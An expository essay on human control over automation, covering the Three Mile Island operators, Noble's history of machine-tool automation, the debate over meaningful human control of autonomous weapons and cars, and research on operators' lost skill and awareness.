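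The operators' defenders reply that misleading instruments caused the error. The control room had no gauge showing how much water covered the core. The indicator light for the relief valve went out when the control system signalled the valve to close, whether or not it had closed. The Atomic Insights blog post *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* argues that the operators had been trained to cut the flow when the pressurizer filled. Even the industry's account, the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, blames both equipment failure and the operators' inability to understand the reactor's condition.

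The reply convincingly explains who was at fault. The operators had noticed trouble and had the authority and working controls to act, but they did not understand what was happening. Yet reactor operators can never look inside the reactor, so they always depend on instruments that someone else chose. If those instruments mislead them, they can use a working override to turn off a safeguard that is operating correctly.

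Removing the people would not have fully solved the problem either. The automatic system started the right pumps but did not detect the stuck valve or close it. More than two hours into the accident, a supervisor who had just come on shift suspected a leak and had a backup valve closed, which stopped the leak. That intervention was badly needed, though another the same morning was disastrous.

After the accident, American regulators told operators of similar reactors to keep the emergency pumps running until the cooling water was at least 50 degrees Fahrenheit below its boiling point. Operators still controlled the pumps, but they had to decide when to turn them off using a measurement directly relevant to the danger. One accident cannot show how often overrides help, but researchers have studied this by comparing many decisions.

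### Two ways to automate a machine tool

A nuclear plant's owners and operators both want to avoid a meltdown, but factory managers and workers may disagree about how fast a machine should run, so the choice of design also decides whose wishes count. The historian David Noble studied one such choice in the American metalworking industry, first in the essay *Social Choice in Machine Design* (1979) and then at greater length in the book *Forces of Production* (2011, first published in 1984).

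Machine tools such as lathes cut metal parts to shape. Before automation, a skilled machinist set the speed and depth of each cut, and so could set the pace of work. Machinists often limited their output to protect their pay rates or make the work last. Managers had been trying to stop them since the nineteenth century.

In 1947, engineers at General Electric (GE) in Schenectady, New York, demonstrated record-playback, one method of automating these machines. A machinist made the first part by hand while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements. Playing back the tape made the machine repeat those movements to within a thousandth of an inch. The tape recorded the machinist's skill directly, and each new part needed a new recording by someone who could make that part.

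Numerical control (N/C) started from the part's blueprint rather than a machinist's movements. A programmer described the part mathematically, worked out the path of the cutting tool, and broke the path into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions on a tape. In principle the operator only had to load the metal, press start and take out the finished part. Noble compares record-playback to a player piano that reproduces a pianist's performance, and N/C to the Jacquard loom, which wove patterns from punched cards.

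The two methods gave different people the power to change the program. With record-playback, a machinist could correct a mistake while making the recording. With N/C, the programmer worked in an office, and someone had to test the finished program on the machine and send it back for correction. Erik Christenson, who surveyed automatic machines in British factories in 1968, found that machinists kept control of the process, and their old pay scale, only where firms used record-playback or another manual programming method.

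### Why managers chose numerical control

GE soon shelved record-playback, while N/C became the standard. Managers had several good technical reasons. The US Air Force wanted complex aircraft parts that required a machine to move along four or five axes at once, and Noble concedes that record-playback could not do this. GE's system also reproduced any error in the template that guided the first cut and added errors of its own. It contained about two hundred electronic tubes, which frightened manufacturers who did not understand electronics. GE's engineers had ideas for fixing some of these problems but ran out of money.

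The Air Force, by contrast, spent at least $62 million on N/C between 1949 and 1959. It paid contractors to install more than a hundred of the machines and learn to use them. Firms that wanted military work had good reason to adopt N/C too, even if a simpler machine would have suited most of their other jobs. Noble argues that N/C therefore never had to compete fairly on cost.

Managers also wanted to depend less on machinists. GE had just been through a bitter strike in 1946, and an article in *Fortune* that year inspired the head of its project. The article promised machines that "cause much less trouble than humans doing comparable work". Earl Troup, who helped sell both systems at GE, told Noble that record-playback left the machinist in control of speed and output, whereas N/C gave that control to management. "Why shouldn't we have control over it?" he asked.

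Noble once asked two managers at a Connecticut plant why operators didn't write their own programs, since most were fairly simple. One of them eventually said, "We don't want them to." The managers had first said that operators couldn't choose the cutting speeds or understand the programming language, but Noble pointed out that operators already chose speeds on ordinary machines and often read the tapes to see what was coming.

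### The same machine in Massachusetts and Norway

N/C did not give managers all the control they had hoped for. Cutting tools wear down, castings vary and programs contain mistakes, so operators still had to adjust the machines to make usable parts. They also used the speed dials to limit output, often running at 70 or 80 percent of the programmed speed. Some managers responded by programming the machines at 130 percent, so an operator who turned the dial to 70 percent would still run them at 91 percent. Others locked the dials and then found that they could not produce good parts.

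By the late 1970s manufacturers were selling N/C machines with small built-in computers, which let someone standing at the machine edit a program. Noble compared two factories of similar size that used them. At GE's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, managers did not let operators edit programs and often kept the controls locked. If a program failed on the evening or night shift, when the programmers had gone home, the machine was likely to stand idle until morning.

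The state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, trained all its operators in programming, and they routinely edited programs on the same type of machine. They changed the order of operations, added or removed steps, and pressed a button to produce a corrected tape. A programmer approved the tape before it went into the library. One programmer said he did not mind the operators' changes, because the operator "knows best".

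Noble attributed the difference mainly to the strength of the Norwegian metalworkers' union. In 1971 the union hired the government's computing centre to study the new technology without the employers. It then won agreements that gave workers a say in new computer systems, and appointed a "data shop steward" to examine each one. Noble warned that Kongsberg was unusual even in Norway.

This comparison is better evidence against automation as the cause than the history of record-playback is, because the two factories had similar machines. It also shows that "design" decides who keeps control only if the term includes the rules of the workplace as well as the technology. The machine's built-in editor made it possible for operators to change a program, but training, union agreements and who held the key to the lock determined whether they could in practice.

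### Noble's critics

Historians disagreed sharply about Noble's book, as the reviews collected in the memorial essay *David F. Noble* (2011) show. Carroll Pursell predicted that it would become a classic. David Brody, a labour historian who shared Noble's interest in workers' control, wrote in *Science* that "the dogmatism of his approach" did the argument a disservice, and complained of a gap between what the military wanted and what industry wanted. Merritt Roe Smith admired the research but found that Noble neglected basic chronology and preferred social and political explanations to economic ones.

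Noble answered the economic criticism by arguing that firms seldom checked whether a new machine had saved the money its supporters promised, so the claim that N/C won because it was cheaper also lacks good evidence. But he could not show that record-playback would have done better, because hardly anyone used it for machine tools. Much of his evidence about motives comes from engineers recalling events some thirty years later. By Noble's own account, manufacturers adopted record-playback widely for industrial robots, so they had no fixed objection to copying a worker's movements.

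Kuttner, the president of a company that worked with N/C, raised a different problem in a letter to The New York Review of Books. He wrote that aerospace firms owned fewer than 10 percent of N/C installations and that most were in small job shops, where in his experience the work made people more skilled. He had a business interest in saying so, but the journalist James Fallows, who had praised Noble's history in his review, agreed that Noble was unpersuasive when he implied that automation almost inevitably strips workers of skill. Noble's own Norwegian example supports Fallows on this.

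### Inevitability and Mumford

Noble's history counts against Ellul's view that efficiency alone determines which method people adopt. The Air Force, GE's managers and the machinists would each have measured efficiency differently, and the method that won suited the parties with the most money and authority. Noble wrote that "technology does not necessitate" and described it as a range of possibilities from which people choose, although past investment makes some much harder to revive.

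Noble also thanked Mumford in his acknowledgements and opened the first part of the book with a quotation from him. Noble's machinists closely resemble the disobedient workers in Mumford's account. At least some managers knowingly chose a machine because it would let them rely less on such people. This is better evidence for that step of Mumford's argument than anything Mumford offered.

Noble's evidence does not support Mumford's further claim that authority passes from people to the system. Noble identified the officers, engineers and managers who made the decisions, and managers in Norway, facing a stronger union, accepted different ones. Operators could still disobey by slowing the machines down. The managers at Lynn did lose some control, because they locked the people who could have fixed a faulty program out of the machine.

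## Meaningful human control as an answer to the worry

At Lynn and Kongsberg, an operator stood at the machine, whether or not managers let him change the program. A weapon or a driverless car may have nobody in that position, or may act too fast for anyone to follow. People who want to stay in control of such a machine need to know what control consists of when nobody intervenes from moment to moment. "Meaningful human control" is the best-known attempt to answer that question. It started as a campaigners' demand about weapons, and philosophers later built a theory on it.

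### A demand about individual attacks

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate through *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper from Article 36, a British group that campaigns for legal limits on weapons. The British government had promised parliament that its weapons would "always be under human control". Article 36 welcomed the promise and thought it implied a ban on fully autonomous weapons. But it wanted the government to define "control", because humans would set some parameters even for a fully autonomous weapon, and the group did not think that was enough. The promise was also in doubt because the Ministry of Defence had written in 2011 that an aircraft that found targets and reported them to a supervisor would need "only a small technical step" to fire on its own, and that this could be entirely lawful.

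Article 36 therefore asked for meaningful control over each individual attack, with at least these elements:

- **Information.** The operator and the planners know enough about the target area, the reason for picking this object, the aims of the mission and the likely effects.
- **Action.** An operator has to do something to start the attack.
- **Accountability.** The people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the result.

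In a later briefing for members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) added that control has to mean more than pressing a button when a computer gives the instruction.

Others soon dropped the words "individual attacks". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), noted that the phrase could then refer to control over attacks, over a weapon's critical functions or over the weapon system as a whole. These are very different demands. A ministry that tests and approves a missile has some control over the weapon system but may never hear about a particular attack.

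The US Department of Defense uses another formula. Its Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might send an armed drone to circle a valley for six hours and attack any vehicle that matches the profile of an enemy tank. She has chosen the valley, the hours and the profile, perhaps with great care, and that may be enough judgment under the US formula. Article 36 would object that if the drone attacks at nine o'clock and again at one, she does not know who was standing near the second tank.

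The American wording can fit very different weapons. A gun that defends a ship against missiles has only seconds to fire, so a person who had to approve each shot would often be too late. Article 36 observed that the legal case for such guns depends on operators understanding the sensors and limiting where and how long the system runs. But "appropriate" sets no minimum, and a government that judges its own weapons will rarely find that they involve too little human judgment.

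### The weapons talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The phrase "meaningful human control" caught on early in these talks. Denmark said that all use of force must remain under such control. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum to the delegates, defined fully autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets without it. But the eleven guiding principles that the parties endorsed in 2019 omit the phrase, stating instead that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons.

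The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until early on Saturday 21 November. Expectations were fairly high. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that government experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument, though not on its legal status. In October, 163 states had voted for negotiations at the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, wanted a ban on systems that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control.

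The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that the United States proposed spending five years on voluntary guidelines instead. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a proposal. A plan by Brazil, Austria and five other countries to negotiate a treaty failed.

The conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. The parties settled on the word "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, while the International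 Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted a missed opportunity. The ICRC had used the campaigners' phrase that same week in the title of its *Autonomous weapons* (2026).

After more than a decade, no treaty requires or defines meaningful human control. Disagreement over binding rules explains much of the delay, and a better definition would not have changed the votes of the states that opposed such rules. But governments that want a rule still have to specify what a weapon must be like to comply.

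### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to supply that definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They mainly wanted to prevent responsibility gaps, in which a machine does harm and nobody can fairly be blamed.

They rejected defining control as being present, because a person whose whole job is to press a button when a light goes on is present but lacks meaningful control. They also rejected defining it as being able to make a difference, because people can make a large difference without understanding the machine or being in a fit state to respond.

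They found a better starting point in a theory of free will. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that people need a kind of control over their actions, called guidance control, to be responsible for them. Guidance control has two parts.

First, the process that leads to the action has to respond to reasons. An agoraphobic man may see that someone in the street needs help, agree that he ought to go, and still be unable to leave the house. His fear overrides a reason he accepts, so he lacks guidance control over staying indoors.

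Second, the process has to be the person's own. A woman who responds sensibly to reasons that a hypnotist planted in her mind does not meet this requirement. To own the process, people must see that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for those effects. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin meets the requirement, since she knows she relied on chance and cannot blame the coin.

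Fischer and Ravizza did not think control requires the ability to do otherwise. In one of their examples, a learner steers a car to the right. Her instructor has a second set of controls and would have turned the car right if she had tried to steer it elsewhere. She guided the car to the right even though she could not have made it go left.

This makes guidance control useful for machines that nobody can interrupt. But it is an odd reply to people who fear losing the power to interrupt them, because Fischer and Ravizza designed it for cases where that power is missing.

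### Tracking

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied the two parts of guidance control to whole systems of people, devices and rules. The first part became the tracking condition, which requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts.

They took the idea of tracking from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a television viewer sees Federer serving for the Wimbledon title, switches off and concludes that he has won. But rain has stopped play, and the BBC is showing last year's final. Federer goes on to win this year too, so the viewer is right, but she doesn't *know* that he won, because she would have believed it even if he had lost. A belief tracks the truth only if it would have been different had the truth been different.

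Applied to a machine, the condition has two halves:

- If the relevant reasons and facts called for an action, the system would perform it.
- If they did not, the system would not.

A system can behave well for a long time and still fail this test. Researchers once trained a program to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, and it was very accurate. But it relied on the snow behind most of the wolves, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

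Tracking the facts is not enough. Suppose an officer does not want to attack a building if children are inside. A drone fails to track the facts if its camera mistakes the children for adults. If it identifies them correctly but attacks anyway because nobody programmed it to hold back, it fails to track the officer's reasons.

Robodebt failed in much the same way as the wolf program, because it responded to people's average earnings instead of what they earned each fortnight. For someone with a steady wage, the two figures were the same.

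Designers can also improve tracking without making the machine more capable. For example, a driverless car that handles cyclists poorly could run in a lane that cyclists don't use.

### Tracing

The second part of guidance control became the tracing condition. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand its capabilities and possible effects. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects.

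The name comes from the way people judge a drunk driver. He may be too drunk to control anything when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to the decision to drink when he knew he would be driving. Likewise, a pilot who has to rely on an automatic collision-avoidance system in a split second may be responsible for not having checked it before take-off. If he did check it but engineers had hidden a fault, responsibility traces back to them.

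The same person has to understand both the system's abilities and their own responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's weaknesses well but assume that the commanders are responsible for how it is used. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. This leaves a responsibility gap, even though everyone means well and every fact is known to somebody.

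The condition is quite demanding for complex weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, drawing on the former war-crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, list what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous drone. The list includes whether the drone can obey the laws of war where it would be used, whether staff could deactivate it at once, whether the enemy could take over its software, and how much training its operators have. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can consider all this merely because a procedure tells them to.

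Meaningful human control does not guarantee good conduct. A commander may know that a weapon cannot obey the laws of war and use it for that reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that this attack meets both conditions, since the weapon does what she wants and she knows what she is doing. The attack is a crime, and the commander clearly committed it.

### Near and distant reasons

A driver on her way home wants to turn the wheel, leave the motorway, get home safely and be rested for work tomorrow. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, arranged such reasons for acting on a scale by how closely they influence what the machine does. The intention to brake now is close, the plan to get home is more distant, and a society's traffic laws and values are more distant still.

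They used the scale to analyse a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on "autopilot" failed to detect a lorry crossing its path. The car responded very well to near reasons, since it would have slowed if the driver had braked. It did not respond to his more distant wish to arrive alive, because it missed the lorry and had no way to recognise that he was not about to step in. A car designed differently might have slowed gradually and stopped at the side of the road once he ignored its warnings.

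Mecacci and Santoni de Sio concluded that more automation can mean more human control if it makes a car respond better to what people want. Shneiderman argued something similar about phone cameras, but Mecacci and Santoni de Sio go further, because in their view the person no longer has to give the command.

Near and distant reasons can conflict. As an illustration, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggested a car that follows the nearest reason unless a more distant one conflicts with it. They imagined two neighbours who drive home past the same accident. Lucy prefers to drive herself, and in thick fog her car swerves round a wreck she hasn't seen. The car overrides her steering to serve her own plan of getting home safely. John sees the wreck, doesn't feel like helping and accelerates. His steering wheel goes loose, his pedals stop working, and the car pulls over and tells him to get out and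 offer help, as the law requires.

Lucy would probably be glad of what her car does. But John's car overrides both what he is doing and what he wants, to follow a rule that other people made. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio said they were not campaigning for cars like John's, and that other designs could give the driver's wishes more weight.

### Four properties for designers

Engineers cannot build a car from two philosophical conditions, so Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, proposed four properties that are more practical. They discussed these using an automated car and a hiring program. The program scores job applicants' video interviews by their faces, words and tone of voice. The employer sets a pass mark, but neither the employer nor the applicants learn how the program arrived at a score.

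1. *The system has explicit moral limits, and it stays within them.* Carmakers already specify the roads and weather in which a car can drive itself. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want designers to specify also where it ought to. A hammer can serve as a weapon, but that is not an acceptable use of it.
2. *People and machine have suitable and compatible pictures of the situation.* If the hiring program treats a steady voice as a sign of conscientiousness and the employer thinks it measures experience, they are not judging the same thing.
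3. *A person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system.* A recruiter who cannot see how the program scores people, and may not change the pass mark, should not take the blame for whom it rejects.
4. *What the machine does is explicitly linked to what particular people did, and those people know they are responsible.* Someone should be able to follow a rejection back to the person who chose the training data or set the pass mark.

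The third property repairs a weakness in the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote that tracing ensures there are people able and motivated to prevent harm, but their definition requires only understanding. An engineer might completely understand a dangerous car and feel responsible for it, yet have no power to delay its sale.

### One second at the wheel, and a brake nobody can stop

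A driver might watch while her car drives itself at 30 metres a second. She is allowed to take the wheel at any time, and the wheel and brakes work. The car sounds an alarm one second before it is too late to avoid a collision by braking. If she needs a second and a half to react, as in the earlier example of the car in fog, she will hit whatever is ahead.

Wiener's time condition already explains why she fails, but the theory of meaningful human control also explains where control broke down. The car did not respond to her wish to arrive safely, so it failed the tracking condition long before the alarm. It also failed the tracing condition if the engineers knew that people need more than a second to take over but thought the driver had accepted the risk, while she trusted the car to warn her in time. The important mistake was in the design of the handover. A ten-second warning would help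 a driver who was awake, and a car that slows down whenever its driver stops responding would also help one who had fallen asleep.

A system can satisfy both conditions even if nobody can intervene while it is working. An example would be an emergency brake that works in a tenth of a second and that the driver cannot cancel. It stops for a pedestrian and ignores a plastic bag, so it responds to the relevant facts and to reasons that the driver, the pedestrian and the legislator share. The engineer who approved it knows that it performs worse in heavy rain, has restricted its use accordingly and accepts that she will have to answer for its mistakes.

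The same brake could fail both conditions. If it stopped the car on a motorway because of a shadow, it would fail the tracking condition, because it would not be tracking the facts. If only the supplier knew about the rain, and only the carmaker felt responsible, it would fail the tracing condition. Someone who asked only whether the driver had an override would miss both problems, and might demand an override that made the brake worse. The operators at Three Mile Island used a working override to turn off the cooling water.

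### How far this answers Mumford

Mumford wanted people who use computers to keep the right of ultimate decision. The Delft philosophers explain how people might keep something like that right while a machine acts alone, but they were not replying to him. Neither Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's paper nor Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's cites Mumford, Wiener or Langdon Winner. They drew mainly on philosophy of action, responsible design and traffic psychology.

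Their account answers part of Mumford's worry. He described systems with no identifiable person in command, which the tracing condition rules out. It also weakens any argument that people have lost control simply because they no longer intervene.

It does much less for redirection, which was Mumford's main concern. Suppose a city council wants cars to move as quickly as possible and installs automatic traffic lights to do this. Ten years later, a new council wants children to be able to walk to school safely, but the lights have no sensors for pedestrians, and only the original supplier can change the software. The lights are still under meaningful human control if the reasons that count are those of the designers and the first council, but not if they are those of the new council, because the lights still do what the first council wanted.

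A defender of the theory could reply that this is what "responsive" means, and that a system which ignores a change in people's reasons has stopped tracking them. That seems the better reading. But it makes meaningful human control depend on matters the two conditions do not cover, such as who may rewrite the software, what rewriting it costs and whether the supplier will cooperate. Baum and Laux's driver can adjust the trigger distance of an emergency brake after seeing how it behaves, which the owner of a sealed brake cannot do, even though the two brakes might behave identically on an ordinary day.

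Mumford's fear of obedient organisations is harder to answer. He thought that soldiers and clerks who might refuse orders had been an important check on their rulers. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio allow that a system may be under the control of a company or a state as well as an individual. An automated army that carried out its general's wishes perfectly could pass both tests if the general understood it and accepted responsibility, though Mumford would have called it a megamachine.

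A system can also pass the tests even if people could not do without it. Winner's electricity grid might respond to its customers' needs and have responsible engineers, but its customers still could not turn it off for a month.

### Are the conditions too vague?

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that critics find meaningful human control ill-defined, too detached from how people actually operate machines, and of little help to designers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven themselves wrote that a system must respond to the relevant reasons often enough, and that how often is enough depends on the setting.

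Two imaginary emergency brakes illustrate the difficulty. Each meets 1,000 pedestrians over the same distance. One stops for 990 of them but also disrupts traffic with 1,000 needless stops. The other stops for 950 and makes ten needless stops. The tracking condition does not determine which brake is under better human control, or whether either is good enough.

The usual reply is that nobody should expect a general theory to contain such numbers. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio treat the two conditions as criteria that a system can meet to varying degrees. Regulators could find out how many needless stops cause crashes and set a limit, much as they do for other safety equipment. Researchers are still working out the details for cars, as in Suryana's (2026) Delft doctoral dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*.

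This reply is reasonable for cars, because one regulator can test every brake against the same standard. It is weaker for weapons, because each army would judge its own systems, mostly in secret, and could set a threshold that its weapons already met. Without agreed tests, "meaningful" control could be interpreted as loosely as "appropriate" judgment.

### Whose reasons count?

The tracking condition requires only that the reasons belong to humans. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately left open whose reasons are relevant, because that is a moral and political question. The scale of near and distant reasons helps people identify whose reasons might be relevant, but it does not determine whether to follow John's or the legislature's.

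Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, found a further ambiguity in the word "reason". It can mean whatever moves a person to act, or a consideration that actually counts in favour of acting, which philosophers call a normative reason. Veluwenkamp argued that a system under meaningful human control has to track normative reasons, and that designing for the wrong kind is morally problematic.

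On this view, the commander who deliberately uses an unlawful weapon no longer seems to pass the tracking test, since her wish for an advantage doesn't justify the attack. That looks like an improvement, but the theory was supposed to identify a responsible person even when that person acts badly. If her weapon is outside meaningful human control because her reasons are bad, the theory needs to include some other sense in which she controlled it.

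Veluwenkamp argued that tracking can help decide who is responsible only if reasons differ from person to person, as when a parent has a special reason to look after his own child. Many consequentialists deny this and think that everyone has the same basic reason to make the world better. If they are right, a machine that tracks one person's reasons tracks everyone's, so tracking cannot help decide who is responsible for it. People who hold such views would have to change the theory of meaningful human control or give up part of it.

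The political version of the problem may matter more. Kulveit and colleagues' 2025 warning about obedient AI systems applies here, because the public could lose influence over all of these systems even if each one tracked its owner's reasons and could be traced back to a well-informed manager. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio can answer that systems should also respond to the rest of society through its laws, which works as long as the public can still change those laws.

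### Responsibility on paper

An organisation can name a responsible person without giving that person any control. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe carmakers who know the limits of their system and of human attention, and make drivers accept the risk in the terms and conditions. A law on human oversight of machines could have the same result if it required only that an overseer be appointed.

The theory's defenders have a good answer to the crudest cases. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that a legal duty alone, however strict, does not create meaningful human control if people lack the training to understand the system or do not feel that its actions are theirs. They add that it would be unfair to hold people criminally responsible if they lack real knowledge and opportunity, and that courts might refuse. The third of the four properties requires the same of designers.

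The definition leaves more room for evasion than this answer suggests. A person need only be "in the position to understand" the system, and a company could claim that of anyone who has received the manual. One such person is enough, so a manufacturer with a hundred thousand cars on the road could point to a single conscientious engineer, even if no driver knew how the cars would behave in snow.

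Someone can also meet the condition when appointed and fail it later. In Gan and Gan's 2026 model, the firm's staff have little checking skill of their own when the automatic checker fails, yet the firm could keep the same names on its list of responsible people. To find out whether those people still meet the condition, it would have to switch the checker off occasionally and measure which errors they catch.

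## Whether operators keep the skill and awareness to take over

Researchers have tested how well pilots, doctors and students work after their automated help is switched off. Many of these tests examine a worry that the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983.

Bainbridge argued that designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate what they can and leave the operator "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". The operator then rarely takes over, and usually only when something has already gone wrong and ordinary actions will not fix it. This operator needs more skill than average but gets less practice than someone who runs the process by hand.

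### Hands, knowledge, awareness and monitoring

Bainbridge's paper makes several claims that later writers often treat as one. The simplest is that physical skills decline without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when, so an expert who has only watched for years may handle the controls like a beginner. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots, corrects too far the other way and overshoots again. Operators who overshoot like this also can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the process or from their own clumsy correction.

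Operators also need to know how the process behaves to work out what to do about an unfamiliar fault. People acquire this knowledge mainly by trying things and seeing what happens, and they recall it less easily if they seldom use it. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never have learned how.

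Even a skilled operator needs an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build this picture. An operator who suddenly has to take over from a machine doesn't have that time, and so lacks awareness of the process. The operator can regain this awareness by spending time with the process, whereas rebuilding a lost skill takes practice.

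Her last claim is that people make poor monitors. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can detect abnormal readings, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Automatic control can also hide a fault. If a tank leaks slowly, its controller lets in more water, so the level looks normal until the valve is fully open and can no longer compensate.

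Bainbridge saw a deeper problem when the owner installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people. The operator can't check each decision as the computer makes it, and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it may not be good enough to evaluate the results either.

These claims could all be true of a plant that automation has made safer. Suppose a plant run by hand has ten emergencies a year and its operators mishandle 5 percent of them, causing one accident every two years. Automation cuts the emergencies to one a year, and the operators, now out of practice, mishandle 20 percent. They are four times as likely to mishandle an emergency, but the plant has an accident only once every five years. Automation would make this plant more dangerous only if they mishandled more than half of the emergencies.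 Bainbridge called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because operators so rarely have to intervene.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

People who only monitor a process have difficulty noticing failures and taking over, which researchers call the "out-of-the-loop problem." Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied it with a navigation task. An expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human experts, handled varying amounts of the decision-making and then failed. People with poor situation awareness, or grasp of what was going on around them, took longer to make decisions after the failure.

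Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Choosing a route requires comparing it with the alternatives, but a person watching a computer choose can read the answer without considering them. People are unlikely to lose a skill during one laboratory experiment, so the result is better evidence about awareness than about skill.

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. For each experiment they calculated a rank correlation, which is +1 if an outcome rises consistently with the degree of automation, −1 if it falls consistently and 0 if there is no pattern. They then averaged the results:

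| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore tended to help while it worked and to hurt when it failed. The first result is the best supported. The figures for awareness and workload are close to what chance could produce, and the correlations show only the direction of an effect, so nobody can use them to calculate how much a given design would reduce performance.

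The trade-off looked much sharper in six experiments comparing automation that only analysed information with automation that also chose what to do. The correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that people who may have to take over should keep some part in choosing actions. That advice is sensible, but only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is weak evidence for it.

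Results also differ between individual experiments. In the 1995 navigation study, awareness fell as automation increased, with a correlation of −0.84. In Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which used a different control task, awareness rose with automation, with a correlation of +0.60. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (2025), Vasta and Biondi describe earlier research on cars as mixed, with some studies finding about the same mental workload as in ordinary driving.

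Jamieson and Skraaning have a more general objection. They doubt that such experiments can predict how people will perform in a reasonably complex system, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways nobody can deduce from the parts. The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students, and only three experiments used experts. How a student performs alone on an unfamiliar simulation is weak evidence of how a trained crew will perform in a power station. The objection is a reason not to choose a plant's level of automation from these averages, but it doesn't show that trained crews are immune, and researchers can test that directly.

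### What airline pilots keep and lose

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots had flown an average of almost 18,000 hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. They flew the simulator with and without various automatic systems, and about every two minutes the researchers asked what they were thinking about.

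The pilots' hand-flying held up fairly well. Only two of the 16 ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows pilots which control movements to make) off. Yet when the pilots flew this way towards the airport, they left their assigned course only once in 48 chances. They strayed from assigned speeds by more than 10 knots in 15 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent when the autopilot was flying. They did worse when they had to abandon a landing and climb away with only the autopilot off, missing 12 of 32 assigned speeds.

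The pilots had much more trouble keeping track of the flight. All of them had learned to navigate by radio beacons, but none still practised it without the flight computer's course as a reference. They remembered how to operate the equipment but lost track of where they were and what came next. Three descended below the published minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

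The researchers also secretly disabled the system that would have warned the pilots of instrument failures, then made instruments fail. When one altimeter gave false readings, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong. But only 11 checked the other altimeters, which were working, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude.

These results agree with a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots and tested them after four months without flying. The pilots kept most of their hand-eye skill but forgot procedures. Bainbridge therefore seems to have been more right about knowledge than about manual skill, at least for pilots who once learned to fly well. Casner and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to future pilots with less basic training.

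Nobody had tested the pilots before they began using automation, so the study does not measure a decline in their skill, although their accounts of their early training suggest that they could once do more. The sample of sixteen volunteers is also small.

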